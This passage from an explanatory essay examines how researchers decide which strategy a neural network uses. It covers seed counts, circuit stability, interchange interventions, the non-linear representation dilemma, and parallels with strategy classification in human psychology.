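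Comparing two training conditions also takes more than a few seeds. The MBB team's guide describes a test of whether strategies are equally common in two groups. Suppose each condition has three seeds, and all three networks use strategy A in one condition while none do in the other. With uniform priors, this result is only about nine times as probable if the frequencies differ as if they are the same. Three seeds per condition can't give stronger evidence of a difference, which is a good reason to follow Liao and Liang in drawing conclusions about groups of conditions rather than single ones. With ten seeds per condition, the ratio is about 18 if nine networks use A in one condition and three do in the other.

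Small groups are also a problem in research on people. According to *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection*, Piray has suggested that many earlier studies had too little statistical power for this kind of comparison.

### When two networks count as having the same strategy

Counting strategies requires a rule for deciding when two networks use the same one. Heads with different numbers can carry out the same strategy, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott lists five ways in which components of two networks may correspond: they may do the same job, be at a similar depth, develop at a similar time, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. He considers the first the minimum requirement and the others useful additional evidence.

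Testing a high-level causal model on two networks means locating its variables separately in each and running interchange interventions. The variable x + y might be in layer 5 of one network and layer 7 of the other. If the interventions have the predicted effects in both, the explanation applies to both. The networks may also differ in the explanation's parameters. Two networks that add a number cue to a unit cue use the same strategy even if one gives more weight to the unit, just as two people can both use weighted adding with different weights.

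Sun and Toneva, whose test distinguished sorting algorithms from counting algorithms, propose a criterion that does not require a description of the strategy. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can examine every such network, they approximate the criterion as follows:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the strategy unchanged.
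2. Measure how closely the internal representations of the original networks and their variants can be mapped onto one another by a linear transformation.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat with new variants.

The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the test can't distinguish the two networks.

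They applied this to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. In line with those findings, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. The families also differ in their training data and design, so a low score between them may not be due to strategy alone. Comparing seeds of one model would be a cleaner test because the data and design would be the same.

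### Variation that comes from the method

The same test depends on knowing which components are outside the circuit, and methods for finding circuits do not always produce the same result. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the circuit researchers find can change when they replace a few examples with others that have the same meaning. Because the network's weights have not changed, such a difference is not evidence about its strategy.

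Their remedy is to run the search many times, each time on a random subset of the examples. A component enters the circuit if a large enough share of the runs include it, and stays out if a large enough share exclude it. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it. The result comes with a guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, that these decisions would survive a certain number of changes to the examples:

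$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

Here τ is the share of runs required, and p_del is the probability of leaving out each example. With τ at 0.95 and p_del at 0.9, the decisions stay the same under any five additions, removals or replacements of examples. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80 percent fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But a method can make the same mistake in every run, so a stable circuit is not necessarily correct.

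Some methods for explaining networks also depend on a random seed. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break a network's internal state into simpler features. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features from the same network. There may also be more than one good explanation of the same behaviour. Liao and Liang cite work in which circuits with almost no components in common each reproduced the same behaviour.

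To separate the two kinds of variation, researchers can repeat the analysis several times on each of several networks, using a measure that does not depend on where the components are, such as IIA. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}}=\sigma^2_{\text{networks}}+\sigma^2_{\text{method}}$$

Suppose an explanation's IIA has a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds when researchers analyse each network once, and 0.08 when they repeat the analysis on one network. The standard deviation due to differences between networks is then √(0.0100 − 0.0064) = 0.06, so most of the observed variance comes from the method.

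In the experiment on conflicting information, the choice of documents introduced far too little error to explain shares as different as 0.10 and 0.98. The point at which training stopped mattered more. Within a single run, the standard deviation of the share across later points in training was typically 0.07, but in one case it was 0.30. A researcher who compares seeds only at the end of training would also attribute this variation to the seed.

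## Does the best-predicting explanation describe the real mechanism?

Psychologists test abstract thinking in children and chimpanzees with two pairs of pictures. The pairs count as alike if each pair contains two matching pictures or if each contains two different ones. At least two procedures give the right answer every time. In the two-check procedure, the subject checks whether each pair matches and answers yes if the two results are the same. In the one-check procedure, the subject records whether the first pair matches but ignores that record, and works out the answer from all four pictures at once without ever recording whether the second pair matches.

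| First pair | Second pair | Answer | Stored in the two-check procedure | Stored in the one-check procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | yes | match, match | match, yes |
| match | differ | no | match, differ | match, no |
| differ | match | no | differ, match | differ, no |
| differ | differ | yes | differ, differ | differ, yes |

The procedures give the same answer on every input, so there are no diagnostic inputs. Their stored values also correspond one to one. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is no, the second pair must differ.

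Some psychologists thought that people store mental images in a form like pictures, and others that they store descriptions in a form like language. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour can never show which form the mind uses if an invertible function turns each picture into a description and back. A theory of descriptions can then copy each step of any theory of pictures by converting the description into a picture, applying the step, and converting the result back.

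Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support this conclusion. One fallacy, he argued, is to consider a theory of descriptions equally credible because it can account for the data that support a theory of images. This objection has some merit. If people rotate a mental picture at a steady speed, we would expect them to take longer to compare two shapes the further one of them is turned. A theory of descriptions can reproduce this pattern by adding that people change the angle in small steps, but nothing about descriptions would have led us to expect small steps.

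### Response times and confidence

It is harder for one theory to mimic another if it has to match more than people's choices. Choices alone are weak evidence even for familiar strategies, because weighted adding can produce the same choices as simpler strategies such as take-the-best and equal weights. Glöckner points out that published estimates of how many people use these simpler strategies are therefore upper limits.

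His 2009 method scores choices, response times and confidence ratings together, so it can distinguish weighted adding from parallel constraint satisfaction, the strategy in which cues and options influence one another. The two strategies make the same choices on all six types of pair in his example, and nearly the same predictions about confidence. But their response times differ, because weighted adding involves the same calculation for every pair, while parallel constraint satisfaction takes longer to settle when the evidence conflicts. The table shows each strategy's choice and relative response time for three of the types.

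| Evidence from four cues | Take-the-best | Weighted adding | Constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best three favour A, weakest favours B | A, −0.17 | A, 0 | A, −0.40 |
| Best favours A, other three favour B | A, −0.17 | B, 0 | B, +0.60 |
| Best two tie, third favours A, weakest favours B | A, +0.83 | A, 0 | A, +0.13 |

The joint likelihood multiplies the probability of the choices by the probability densities of the times and the ratings:

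$$L=\prod_j \binom{n_j}{m_j}(1-\varepsilon)^{m_j}\varepsilon^{\,n_j-m_j}\;\prod_i N\big(x_i;\,\mu_T+R_T t_i,\,\sigma_T^2\big)\;\prod_i N\big(y_i;\,\mu_C+R_C c_i,\,\sigma_C^2\big)$$

As before, m_j of the n_j choices on type j match the strategy, and ε is its error rate. N(x; μ, σ²) is the normal density with mean μ and variance σ². On trial i, x_i is the logarithm of the response time and y_i is the confidence rating. The strategy's relative predictions for these are t_i and c_i, and R_T and R_C scale the predicted differences. The model has seven free parameters, or six for a strategy that predicts equal times, so Glöckner compares strategies by BIC.

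Whether the times help depends on the size of the effect. Suppose each of the six types appears ten times, and the slowest type takes one standard deviation longer than the fastest. If the person uses constraint satisfaction, the times should favour it over weighted adding by about 3.3 units of log-likelihood on average. If the difference is half as large, the advantage falls to about 0.8, less than the penalty of 1.4 for the extra parameter. This is consistent with Glöckner's simulations, in which the method classified most users of constraint satisfaction correctly when the effect was large but misclassified many as weighted adders when it was small.

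The extra measures also helped when choices differed. With an error rate of 25 percent, they raised the share of equal-weights users who were classified correctly from 79 to 94 percent, and the share of guessers classified correctly from 61 to 83 percent.

### Internal states as another measure

Psychologists developed this method for people, and none of the network studies described here calculates such a joint likelihood. But the formula would work for a network if a reading from its internal state replaced the response time and the value of one of the strategy's variables replaced t_i. For instance, researchers could read from each layer whether the second pair matches and score that reading together with the answer.

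Multiplying the probabilities of different measurements assumes that their deviations from the predictions are independent. The measurements themselves can be correlated. Confident answers tend to be fast, for example, and Glöckner explains that this is not a problem as long as the strategies predict the correlation. In a network, however, an unexpected internal state and an unexpected answer are likely to come from the same computation, so multiplying their probabilities would overstate the evidence.

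A successful reading also may not show that the network uses what the researcher has read. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. In the one-check procedure, the note about the first pair carries information that nothing uses. The procedure never stores whether the second pair matches, yet a reading that can compare the two stored values will recover this perfectly, though one that only adds up weighted values cannot.

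### Four predictors checked against attention

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, combined evidence from predictions, attention patterns and interventions. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. The sequences came from K sources, each with its own table of probabilities. They compared each network with four ideal predictors, of the same kinds as the algorithms Park and colleagues had used. Each predictor either memorises the training sources or generalises from the current sequence, and uses either single symbols or pairs.

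The distance from a predictor π to the network's predictions π_θ is an average over sequences from training sources (S) and sequences from new ones (D_T):

$$D(\pi,\pi_\theta)=\tfrac12\big\langle \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big\rangle_{S}+\tfrac12\big\langle \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big\rangle_{D_T}$$

The new sources are there because a network that has memorised its training sources does badly on them.

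By this measure, nearly all the networks began by generalising from single symbols. With few sources, they then memorised, at first using single symbols and gradually using pairs. With many sources, they switched abruptly to generalising from pairs. With an intermediate number, they generalised from pairs for a while and later memorised.

Gibson and colleagues then checked where the networks' attention went.

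| Predictor that the network matches | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Either single-symbol predictor | Spreads over the sequence | Not used to tell them apart |
| Generalising from pairs | Focuses on the preceding symbol | Focuses on symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one |
| Memorising from pairs | Focuses on the preceding symbol | Spreads over the sequence |

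The attention patterns changed at the same points in training as the predictions did. They distinguish the two pair-based strategies but not the two single-symbol ones, whose predictions are also hard to tell apart when there are many sources. To separate the single-symbol strategies, the researchers replaced what each connection carried with an average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the output changed. The current symbol played essentially no role in networks that generalised from single symbols, whereas in networks that memorised from single symbols, later components combined it with the frequencies to retrieve a stored table.

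Each kind of evidence therefore filled a gap left by another. The circuits are still approximate, since networks restricted to slightly altered versions of them kept much but not all of their performance. Gibson and colleagues also found that a simplified version of the circuit for memorising from pairs can, with some designs, generalise from pairs as well as the usual circuit does. So even if a network matched the best generalising predictor, that would not show which of the two circuits it uses.

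### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Interventions can help answer such questions. For example, overwriting the result for the first pair can change the answer in the two-check procedure but not in the one-check procedure. However, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that the usual tests, including interchange interventions, can fail to rule out a great many explanations.

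They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they did so in two ways.

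They began by running every possible subset of the network on its own, and found 85 subsets, or circuits, that computed the function perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations at every step. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values, accepting only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

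As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm method. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match by the algorithm method, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These numbers need some care because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. That difference may matter little to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. The task is also a very weak test because, apart from some noise, it has four inputs, which allow only 12 swaps between different inputs, each with two possible results. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, although there was no clear further drop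 beyond four functions.

The problem also appeared on a larger task. They trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

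Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to groups of neurons in their search. Researchers usually look for combinations of neurons instead. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's internal state in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable. They then swap the values of those coordinates and convert the result back into an ordinary internal state.

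Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, some map will give a perfect match between the network and the algorithm. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer.
- From every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
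- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The last assumption means that "any algorithm" covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Give every internal state that can arise a code in which each coordinate, on its own, identifies the whole state. This is possible because the states can be listed, while there are too many real numbers to list.
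2. Read each variable's value from the coordinate assigned to it. Since that coordinate identifies the state, it contains everything needed to work out the value. The spare coordinate keeps a record of the variables from earlier layers.
3. Consider the new combinations of coordinates that swaps create. Each one determines what the algorithm would answer after that swap.
4. Make the map convert each new combination into an unused internal state from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough of these states, again because they are too numerous to list.

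In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than states that lead to each answer. The idea resembles Anderson's because an invertible function makes one process look like another, but here the copy also passes tests on internal states. The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer has, so it does not show that anyone could find such a map in practice.

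Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible neural networks as maps. One task was a version of the two-pairs task that used lists of numbers instead of pictures. The IIA of the two-check procedure was nearly perfect in every layer with these maps, but dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the internal state. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item and then computes the answer directly, IIA stayed at about 50 percent with every map. The researchers think the maps were not powerful enough to find this algorithm.

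More worryingly, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of more than 80 percent for the two-check procedure in networks with random weights. In the indirect-object task, they reached 100 percent in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The algorithm for that task has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B ... A" or "A and B ... B". These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that performs the task. They show that a flexible map can learn the algorithm itself, so a network can pass the test without having learned it.

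### Restricting the map and changing the inputs

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only after full training, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's skill. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A linear map also could not turn the one-check procedure into the two-check procedure, because no weighted sum of the values stored by the one-check procedure gives the result for the second pair.

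This remedy has two problems. A linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. Networks may also store some variables in a non-linear code, which a linear test will miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that use one to repeat sequences of symbols, although they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma, because they see no principled way to decide how flexible it should be.

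Testing on new inputs helps, but they have to differ enough from the training inputs. The flexible maps did well on held-out sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested them with entirely different names, IIA was low. The maps therefore did not provide a general account of how the network chooses between two people. Running the same search on a network with random weights is another useful control, since any success there must come from the map.

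Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some map lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. Even a very contrived map gives us that control, so they would say the network implements the algorithm. By this standard, even the one-check procedure implements the two-check procedure, because the theory allows the change needed to imitate a different first result, which is to rewrite the rule that produces the final answer.

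Geiger and colleagues do not think that every implementation is a good explanation. If we wanted to understand only one fixed behaviour of one network, they argue, it is hard to see what we could ask for beyond an implementation. But we usually also want to know what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training. Suppose a child uses the two-check procedure to compare pairs of faces and has also learned to tell up from down. We would expect the same procedure to work at once for pairs of arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because it only covers the states used to build it. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

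Requiring both control and generalisation rules out the maps that failed on new names, but it gives no way to predict which maps will generalise.

### What an IIA of 70 percent could mean

Pîslar and colleagues warned that an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70 percent can come from a mostly correct explanation or a misleading one, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Suppose there are two possible outputs and the explanation predicts that 30 of 100 swaps will change the answer. If none of the swaps changes it, the explanation is wrong about those 30 but right about the other 70, so its IIA is still 70 percent.

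| What happens in the network | Correct on the 30 swaps that should change the answer | Correct on the other 70 | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The location has no effect | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| The explanation holds for 40% of swaps, and the rest are like coin tosses | 21 | 49 | 70% |

Reporting the two kinds of swap separately would show that the location has no effect. A balanced test like that of Sasaki and colleagues would also show this, because the location would score 50 percent.

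The second row could still describe several situations. The explanation may be true of only one group of inputs, and swaps would then succeed reliably only if both inputs belong to it. That group would contain about 63 percent of the inputs, since 0.63 squared is 0.40, and swaps between new inputs of the same kind should also succeed. Alternatively, the location may have a weak influence on the output for every input, in which case no such group will exist. If the researchers used a flexible map, the 70 percent may also come from the map itself, since Sutter and colleagues got more than 80 percent from networks with random weights.

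A simple explanation with exceptions can also be better than a complicated one without any. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the two-check procedure except that it treats one pair of different items as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit perfectly, but we could also say that the network follows the simple procedure and misjudges this pair, which would help to explain the wrong answer. We can test this claim by copying the internal state for the misjudged pair into other inputs, which should have the same effect as copying the state for a real match. The simple explanation is mostly true if the failures in the other 30 percent of swaps can be explained in this way, but probably not if each failure needs a separate explanation.

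### Prediction or parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set stricter conditions on the parts of an explanation. They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that have to add up to the original weights. As few pieces as possible should matter for any one input, and the network should behave the same on that input when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. They regard pieces that meet all these conditions as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist.

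Even these conditions may leave several equally faithful decompositions. Using fewer pieces for each input may require more complicated pieces, so researchers could divide the same weights differently depending on how they balance the number of pieces used against their simplicity. Each division might still pass every test in which pieces are removed.

One response is that this doesn't matter. If two explanations predict the same results for every input and every intervention, no experiment can distinguish them, and someone who wants to forecast or control the network can use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

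The opposing view is that an explanation has to identify the parts and steps the network really uses. Researchers test only some interventions, and an explanation that identifies the wrong parts may fail on an untested one. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a network uses the two-check procedure might try to change its answers by overwriting the stored result for the first pair, but the answers would stay the same. Knowing the parts also makes it easier to improve a partial explanation. Zhang and colleagues could repair their circuit because they knew which attention heads it included and could search among the others.

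Defenders of the first view can count the failed overwriting as another wrong prediction and judge a repair by how well it predicts new decisions. The two views then differ in practice only over which interventions an explanation must predict. If researchers may rewrite the rule for the final answer whenever they "change the first result", the one-check and two-check procedures are equivalent, but if they may change only the stored value, a single experiment can distinguish the procedures.
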